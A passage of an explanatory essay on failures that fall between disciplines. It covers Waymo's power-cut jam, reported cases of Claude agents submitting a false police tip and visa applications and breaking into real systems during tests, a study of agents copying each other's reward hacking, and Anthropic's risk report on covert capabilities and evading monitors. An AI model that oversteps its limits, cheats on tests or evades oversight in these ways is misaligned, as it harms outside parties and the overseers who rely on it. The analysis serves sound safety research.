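Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. It suspended service 55 minutes after requests surged. In the invented example, a surge at the 10% rate would leave 60 cars waiting after ten minutes and 330 after 55. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the March hearing that the company had kept going so that passengers could finish their trips. Waymo could have let them finish while accepting no new passengers.

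The software still contributed to the jam, even though it worked as Waymo intended. It determined how often a car would stop and request help, and Jain himself included its caution among the causes. Waymo's main remedy was to change this behaviour. The jam depended on two decisions: how readily the cars would request help, and how many people would be there to answer. Each was reasonable for an ordinary day, but together they were unsafe in a large power cut, which makes the jam a multidisciplinary failure mode. Koopman's explanation accounts better for the hotline and the late suspension, which were matters of staffing and management.

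Smith also sees a design problem in where the cars wait. He argues that a car that pauses in a lane of traffic, where a human driver would not, may not deserve its classification as "Level 4", the industry's term for a vehicle that can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. He has long asked for a minimum standard for what counts as such a condition. If the cars had been able to wait at the kerb, slow answers would still have delayed their passengers but blocked far fewer streets. Cruise's robotaxi was wrong to pull over with a woman underneath it, but a car at an unlit traffic light has much less reason to stay where it is.

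The role of mobile networks remains uncertain. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the power cut had knocked out cellular networks, and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. Smith listed this as one possibility, and another was that the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo then attributed the delays to the number of requests, and didn't mention mobile networks in its December statement or its January filing. The high share of cars that eventually drove on doesn't rule out lost connections, because a connection can drop and return. The cause affects the remedy, since extra assistants can't help a car they can't reach.

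### What has changed since

Waymo told the commission in January that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Jain said at the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Reducing requests in this way is more effective than hiring. In the invented example, twice the staff could handle a request rate of 10% but not 15%, while cutting the rate to 1% would let the original staff clear a queue of 180 cars in about 21 minutes.

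Removing the assistants' check takes away a safeguard. Suppose assistants corrected one mistake in every 500 requests. In an outage with 7,000 crossings, 10% of which would have produced a request, removing the check would lead to one or two wrong decisions at dark junctions. That may be worth accepting to keep streets clear, but a wrong decision could cause a serious collision. Waymo's filing doesn't include how often assistants disagreed with the cars, so outsiders can't weigh the actual risk against the benefit.

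Waymo has been reluctant to share other figures too. At the commission's conference on 9 January, its lawyer argued that even the total number of stops was a trade secret, which the judge questioned. Waymo released the number three weeks later. At the city's hearing on 2 March, Cooper admitted that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. But the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

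San Francisco, which can't regulate robotaxis itself, asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them with local agencies. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, also want extra permit conditions for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for its new rules to address.

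Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May 2026 how it would protect passengers during major disruptions. They approved its expansion in August (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had cited the San Francisco power cut in objecting that stopped Waymos could block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled this objection outside the scope of their review because the DMV oversees safety on the road. In September, Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed new rules on administrative matters such as permits and airports. The rules did not cover power cuts or emergency plans, though the proceeding remained open.

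By then Waymo's cars had jammed streets again, during the Fourth of July fireworks. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that flooded streets stranded several more cars in November and Waymo paused its service. Marking a region as blacked out does not help with crowds or floods, which can also stop many cars at once.

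Five days later, Waymo withdrew its cars from the city at 4 a.m., before more storms arrived, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Koopman had recommended something similar. Withdrawing the cars removes the hazard instead of relying on assistants to manage it, but it also leaves people without a ride, a problem that will grow as more people depend on robotaxis. Smith had told ABC7 after the July jam that keeping the cars away could only work in the short term, because hospital technicians and night cleaners still have to travel.

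## AI agents that acted on live websites and copied each other's cheating

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening web pages, running code or filling in forms, and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Most current agents are built on large language models, and companies often run many at once, as Waymo does with its cars. Waymo's cars held each other up in the power cut because they shared streets and remote staff. AI agents can affect each other more directly, because one often reads what another has written.

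At least five kinds of specialist share responsibility for an agent. The people who train the model influence what it does when an instruction is vague or something blocks the task. Test designers write the test tasks, and network engineers control which computers the agent can reach. Security staff monitor its actions, and legal staff inform outsiders when something goes wrong. One group's mistake may do no harm while another group's safeguard holds. For example, a model that pushes past obstacles can't hurt anyone outside a sealed test, and an open internet connection is less risky if the model only reads.

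### A false murder tip and twenty visa applications

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. On 18 July Claude submitted a form there, indicating that it might have information about a murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

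An Anthropic model also applied for US visas. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official who said the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August through the department's public form. The department processed none of them.

Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on access to data, and got round the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic didn't name the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude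 couldn't complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right about what happened, and the police and the State Department confirm parts of it, but the risk also depends on what could have happened. The tip didn't reach detectives because it was classed as spam in the police site's records, and that safeguard wasn't Anthropic's. A more convincing tip might have reached them and wasted their time, or pointed them towards an innocent person. Paté-Cornell's warning against dismissing near misses applies here.

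Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed the problem. The White House task force that deals with AI companies said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, more than two months after the false tip and about four months after the first visa application. If someone had spotted the May application within two months, Anthropic could have changed the test before the model sent the other 19.

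The Philadelphia police responded that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police complained they had heard nothing for months. The White House task force told all AI companies that reporting and remedying such incidents was "not optional", though Curi and colleagues note that it didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

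Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Cutting off access is the stronger measure because it works even if the model still behaves badly. However, customers use agents on the live web, and a test on copied pages may miss problems that appear only on real ones.

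### What each group could take for granted

Anthropic hasn't published what each of its teams expected of the others, so the assumptions in this table are inferences from what happened. Each would have been reasonable to someone who knew only one part of the work.

| Field | A likely assumption about the others | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Tests keep a persistent model away from real systems | The model worked on live websites |
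| Test design | The model will choose harmless tasks, or stop before it submits anything | It sent a murder tip and visa applications |
| Network access | The tasks mostly involve reading, so an open connection is low-risk | Some tasks involved filling in forms |
| Security monitoring | Dangerous behaviour will look like an attack | A submitted form looks like ordinary web traffic |
| Legal reporting | Monitoring will quickly find anything outsiders need to know | Finding the tip took more than two months |

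The false tip is the clearest example of such a gap, and persistence doesn't explain it well. The obvious example task for a page for sending tips is to send one, so the model may have been doing roughly what the test asked, but on a live site where nobody should have let it. Submitting the form is safe on a copy of the site but unsafe on the real one, and an analyst using STPA would look for that sort of difference.

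Choosing pages at random made the problem hard to foresee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false entry could do harm on one page in 5,000. A designer who checked 100 pages before the test would have a 98% chance of finding no such page, but a test covering 100,000 pages would include about 20.

### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents that summer, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The evidence that the cause lay between groups is stronger for these incidents, because Anthropic has described the set-up in more detail.

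The tests came from Irregular, an outside company. The instructions described the test environment as simulated and without internet access, but did not limit where the models could look, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the live internet, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

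The other decisions would have been sensible in a sealed network. Engineers usually switch off a model's safeguards against hacking for such tests to learn what it can do, and they have to tell it to attack something. The open connection made both decisions dangerous. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two problems in how its models behaved. Its researchers later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. A better-behaved model might have stopped when the evidence showed that the systems were real, and in some cases the models did try to stop.

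Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes how hard it was to find every case. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. This result is reassuring about break-ins but is weaker evidence about milder behaviour. Anthropic published it on 9 September, seven weeks after the false tip, and discovered the incidents in its October report only later in September.

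Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among 141,006, or about four in 100,000. BTW Media, a news site, warns against turning these counts into a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, task, set-up and date. A second set of tests shows how much the conditions matter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The tests aren't directly comparable, but a rate of four in 100,000 would have predicted no incidents in the institute's 43 runs.

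Anthropic paused some training after the summer's incidents and moved several teams to security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also built a program that monitors for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If the program detects the attempt, it protects outsiders even when the test designers and network engineers have misunderstood each other. But it may not detect a false entry in a public form, particularly in a test that is supposed to have web access.

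### An experiment on copied cheating

Each of the four break-ins involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents, so the break-ins don't show what happens when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six frontier models. Vaid fixed the design and main analysis of each experiment in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

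Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave each agent a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and forbade them to bypass the tests or write special code for particular test inputs. An agent cheated if it did either to make the faulty test pass.

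In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most of these experiments, an automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct code. The results below are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments.

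| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour has cheated | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour has cheated | 44% |

The gap between 4% and 94% probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. These figures appear to come from teams in which cheating arose by itself, and some problems may be easier to cheat on. On those problems, an agent would be more likely to have a cheating teammate and also more likely to cheat without one. Vaid avoided this problem in other experiments by placing the cheat in the record, and the effect was still large. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from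 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, an older model.

The same model's starting rate of cheating was 7% in one experiment and 44% in another, which is a reason for caution about single-agent tests in general. Much of the variation seems to come from one sentence, in which agents were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The sentence was only meant to describe how the check worked. Of the agents that worked alone and had the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

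Vaid then placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but this time no label showed whether the system had accepted that code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

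Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, but 82% did when it was labelled "accepted". Adding a note to the record that auditors had later withdrawn the approval reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%.

Evidence is mixed on whether the habit carries over to new work. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

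### Permission or a method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, because it shows what the system will accept. They may also learn the method from it, because it contains code that passes a test no correct program can pass.

If agents copy a cheat because it was labelled as accepted, engineers should make sure that the system doesn't accept cheats. If seeing the code is enough, they need to keep cheats out of the record even after rejecting them. Changing only the label made a large difference to how often agents copied the same cheat, which supports the explanation that they treat acceptance as permission. But the AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated, so the example seems to matter even without approval. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats would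 stop the spread.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently from the other models. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. Zero cheats in 84 cases is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%, and the result may not hold for other tasks or other Claude models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

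### Why a single-agent rate is misleading for a group

Suppose a company has three agents write versions of the same program, one after another, and relies on at least one being honest. In tests, each agent cheated 7% of the time when working alone. An analyst who treats the agents as independent would multiply the three rates to get the chance that all of them cheat. But if each agent can read the earlier ones' accepted work, Vaid's 94% rate applies to the second and third agents instead of 7%.

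```
Independent agents:        0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07  = 0.00034  (about 1 in 2,900)
Agents that see cheats:    0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94  = 0.062    (about 1 in 16)
```

The second figure is about 180 times the first. Even if the true rate of cheating after seeing a cheat were 60%, all three agents would cheat about one time in 40, which is still more than 70 times the estimate that assumes independence.

Rain caused both of the delivery robot's detectors to miss, and neither miss made the other more likely. Here, however, the first agent to cheat makes the others more likely to cheat. Adding a third detector that failed in the same rain left the robot no worse off, but adding agents can make a team worse because a larger team is more likely to include an agent that starts cheating.

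The next table applies the same rates to teams whose members all read a shared record. Each agent has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round. In the second round, the chance is 94% if the record contains an accepted cheat and 4% if it doesn't.

| Agents in the team | Chance of at least one cheat in round one | Expected share cheating in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 27% |
| 16 | 69% | 66% |
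| 64 | 99% | 93% |

The agents are identical in all three rows, so a test of one agent alone would give 7% each time. More tests of single agents would not reveal the figures in the last column, because an agent working alone has no record to read. The calculation is only an illustration, since it uses one model's results and assumes every agent reads everything. Cheating spread more slowly in Vaid's networks, where agents saw only six neighbours and no labels.

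Vaid recommends testing models while they can see other agents' graded work. This would detect the largest effect, but the result would still depend on team size, the labels and test length. In the networks, cheating was still rising in the last round, so a test that stopped two rounds earlier would have given a lower figure.

It is harder to say how often this would happen in a real company, because every task in the experiments was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. If only one real task in 1,000 has a test that honest work can't pass, agents will rarely have this reason to cheat. But teams of agents often keep shared code and notes for a long time, so one accepted cheat could influence many later tasks.

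Responsibility for preventing agents from copying each other's cheating is divided. The model's developer trains the agent, another company may build the shared record, and the customer's programmers usually write the tests. A faulty test is an ordinary mistake, and a record of accepted work is useful to a team. Vaid suggests that a system should label work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. To adopt this, the people who write the tests would have to know that agents treat work marked as passing as an example to follow.

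## Judging the risk of a frontier AI model

Vaid's experiments measured one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of task. The developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, has to answer a much broader question: whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe in any of the ways people might use it. Several developers have adapted the risk-based approach to this question, and some laws now require them to.

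The developer starts by naming a catastrophic outcome, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model could make that outcome substantially more likely. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, the threshold for automated AI research is double the rate of progress before AI assistance. Testers then check whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, or if they can't tell, the developer adds safeguards, such as programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Finally, the developer makes a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the residual risk is acceptable.

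A capability threshold determines how much protection the developer must provide, much as a severity class does for an airliner. Unlike Boeing's severity classes, though, capability thresholds usually don't come with a maximum failure rate.

### What aviation has and AI developers lack

Boeing could estimate the rate of false stick-shaker warnings from years of flight records. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI models, and even a record with no catastrophes would be weak evidence of safety. If a model gets through a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as three per billion, by the same calculation as for the delivery robot. At that rate, a service that handled a billion conversations a day would average three catastrophes a day. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the count has to restart with each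 new model.

An airliner has a fixed use. Its makers know the speeds and altitudes it will fly at and the loads it will carry, and they train the people who fly it. A general-purpose model may write a wedding speech and also run a company's servers, and its developer often learns of a new use only after customers have found it.

AI developers also lack a settled list of hazards like the one aircraft engineers have from decades of accident reports. Anthropic's report covers three kinds of catastrophe, which involve misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the core threats do not include cyberattacks, although Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that year. Analysts can search for missing hazards with methods such as STPA, which some researchers have applied to frontier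 models. But Anthropic's argument that it had considered enough pathways to disaster was essentially that it had thought hard and found no others.

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall.

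Anthropic was concerned that a model with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later disaster more likely. It described eight ways this could happen. For example, a model could do deliberately poor safety research, hide flaws in code to help a future model, copy itself to outside computers, or interfere with a government's decisions.

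To estimate the total risk, Anthropic divided misalignment into kinds. For each kind, it multiplied how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to miss it. It rated most of these factors in words rather than numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely it is | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, because staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
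| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with likelihood | Low |

The known kind includes behaviour like the "persistence" that led Claude to work around restrictions. Anthropic considered this behaviour a concern but not a potential catastrophe, because the models seemed to be trying to complete their tasks. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 affected real organisations.

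The ratings for the unknown kinds depend heavily on Anthropic's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". These are the abilities a model would need to undermine the tests and monitoring that Anthropic uses to check its behaviour. Finding no misaligned actions is good evidence that there are none if models can't hide them, but much weaker evidence if they can.

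Two of the factors that Anthropic multiplied depend on the same premise, that the model lacks strong covert capabilities. A model that could deceive its testers could probably also evade its monitors, so such capabilities would be a common cause failure, like the rain that made both of the delivery robot's detectors fail. In an example with invented numbers, a model without these capabilities has a 1% chance of being dangerously misaligned despite passing its tests, and monitoring would miss the resulting harm 5% of the time. For a model with them, the figures are 5% and 80%. Anthropic thinks such capabilities are unlikely, so the example gives them a 10% chance.

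```
Weak covert capabilities:      0.01 × 0.05                  = 0.0005   (1 in 2,000)
Strong covert capabilities:    0.05 × 0.80                  = 0.04     (1 in 25)
Overall:                       0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.04    = 0.00445  (about 1 in 225)
```

The overall risk is about nine times what it would be if the model's covert capabilities were known to be weak, and nine-tenths of it comes from the unlikely case that they are strong. Running more of the usual tests would barely reduce the risk, because a model with strong covert capabilities might pass those too.

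Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed and might recognise tests more often than it thought. A model that can recognise tests could behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it. The outside evaluator METR (2026) had made this its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report in March.

### Why METR agreed, and why its reason matters

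METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk was low. However, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

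A developer can give three main reasons why a model won't cause a catastrophe: it isn't able to, it isn't inclined to, or somebody would stop it. These reasons stop being true at different times. The first stops being true as models become more capable. Good alignment training might carry over to a successor trained the same way, and good monitoring can protect against a more capable model until the model learns to evade it.

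Inability is the best of the three while it lasts, because nobody has to trust a model that can't do the damage. Similarly, a delivery robot too light to hurt anyone doesn't need a perfect detector. But the robot's makers can keep it light, while AI developers are working to make their models more capable. If METR is right, Anthropic is steadily removing the main reason the risk was low.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task that AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. Between 15 July and 20 October, when METR published its review, that trend would have lengthened the tasks by about 85%. Task length doesn't directly measure whether a model can sabotage research or evade monitoring, but a long covert plan would presumably require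 similar skills. Any conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability therefore needs to be reassessed often.

Testers are also finding it harder to establish what models can't do. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. Anthropic had a similar problem. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the models scored so well on the company's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests no longer showed how much further their abilities went.

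A model's limited ability also protects against some dangers better than others. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that its evidence was strongly reassuring about plans that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without detection, but less so about harm from a single action. For each pathway to harm, the company recorded how much reassurance came from the model's abilities, its inclinations and the chance of detection. This is useful because readers can see which conclusions need revising when one of the three changes.

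Automated research raises the same issue. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning should come before the danger. But a developer that notices the crossing months later has lost some of the time the threshold was supposed to provide.

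These reviews are only partly independent. METR based its misalignment review solely on Anthropic's internal report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied the approach more widely, assessing the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

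### Biology: testing the model or testing the system

A capability test usually measures the model alone, but harm depends on what a person can do with the model. The best evidence on this difference comes from biology. By 2025, frontier models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, which suggested they might help untrained people make dangerous viruses.

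In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training, an introduction to AI tools and a statement of each task's goal. The developers' safety classifiers were turned off, so they did not block the models' answers.

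The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55% of those without AI), but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

A trial from the same period, done entirely on computers, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. Several findings from the laboratory trial may explain why this advantage didn't carry over to lab work. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Participants also had to learn physical skills such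 as keeping a culture sterile, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is fairly good evidence against a huge benefit for novices from mid-2025 models, but it can't exclude a moderate one. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues estimated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

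The study also measured one system, made up of novices, the models of that summer and a well-stocked laboratory. The work would have been harder if the participants had needed to obtain materials or combine the steps into one process. Experts might get more from the same models, because they can recognise a bad answer. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held the participants back.

Anthropic treated its later models as more dangerous than the trial alone would suggest. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in October that the company had strong biological safeguards because it had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people. Amodei added that the company had blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for weapons. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated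 the model as reaching its lower threshold, for help with existing weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Once a model reaches a threshold, its safeguards become part of the system that needs testing. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers were not running on 133 million chats with contractors. No test of the classifiers would have found this gap. Suppose classifiers stop 99% of the dangerous requests they check, but 5% of dangerous requests arrive by a route where the classifiers are switched off. About 6% of dangerous requests then get through. Improving the classifiers to stop 99.9% would only reduce this to 5.1%, whereas switching them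 on everywhere would reduce it to 1%. The people who train a classifier can measure how well it works, but they need somebody else to tell them which traffic never reaches it.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Probabilistic risk assessment combines such parts. An analyst traces the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimates the probability of each step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version for AI systems, with a workbook to guide assessors. They look for hazards by working through different aspects of the system, because there are too many possible hazards to list. Then they trace causes forwards to their effects, as in FMEA, and backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. They also record how uncertain each estimate is and why they chose it. Anthropic's formula for misalignment, published a year later, has a similar structure but mostly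 uses words where an assessor would use numbers.

Part of such a model might estimate how many extra biological attacks novices would carry out each year because of AI help. Two of the inputs below come from the laboratory trial, and the rest are invented.

| Input | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people who attempt an attack each year | 10 | Invented |
| Chance that one of them completes the core laboratory tasks without AI | 6.6% | Hong and colleagues |
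| Increase in that chance with AI help | 32% | Hong and colleagues |
| Chance that the safeguards fail to block the help | 10% | Invented |
| Chance that every other step succeeds | 1% | Invented |

```
10 × 0.066 × 0.32 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00021 extra attacks a year  (about 1 in 4,700 years)
```

The 32% is Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the three core tasks, with a plausible range from a 31% decrease to a 135% increase. At the top of that range, the result is about one extra attack in 1,100 years. With the 32% estimate and the safeguards off, it would be one in 470 years. If the other steps were also ten times as likely to succeed, it would be one in 47 years.

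Critics object that such calculations give false precision. Three of the five inputs behind "one in 4,700 years" are guesses, and the other two come from a trial of older models on simplified tasks. Yet the result looks like a figure from aviation, and a manager might compare it with some tolerable limit and approve the model. In Boeing's analysis of MCAS, multiplying by a doubtful one-in-a-thousand figure similarly made a hazardous failure seem acceptable. Such calculations also leave out any pathway that nobody has thought of, so the total can be far too low even if every input is right.

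Defenders reply that a risk assessment without numbers still relies on guesses. A developer that calls a risk "low" and releases the model has decided that the probability is small enough, without saying what it is. Two reviewers can agree on "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. Outsiders can also check a number more easily. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on evidence from after the model's release because it considered the report's evidence inadequate.

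The defenders have the better argument as long as developers publish ranges and use them to decide what to investigate next. In the biology example, the trial considerably narrowed the estimated effect of AI help, while the guesses about safeguards and the remaining steps could each be wrong by a factor of ten. The developer would therefore learn more from checking whether its classifiers cover every route than from measuring the effect of AI help more precisely. The critics are right that developers shouldn't decide whether to release a model from the final figure alone, since it is only as reliable as the worst guess used to calculate it.

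## What the cases share, and why such failures are missed

The table compares the incidents from the earlier sections. It leaves out Anthropic's risk assessment, which concerned accidents that haven't happened, and Vaid's experiments, where the faulty tests were deliberate.

| Incident | Fields involved | Assumption nobody checked | Was any part faulty? | How it came to light | Did the first fix hold? |
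|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Flight controls, cockpit alerts, pilot behaviour | Pilots would quickly recognise and counter MCAS | Yes, a sensor | A fatal crash | No, a second aircraft crashed |
| Cruise dragging | Sensing, mapping, post-crash rules | The car could tell when it was safe to pull over | No hardware or software fault, but a map label was wrong | A severe injury | Unknown, as Cruise later ceased operations |
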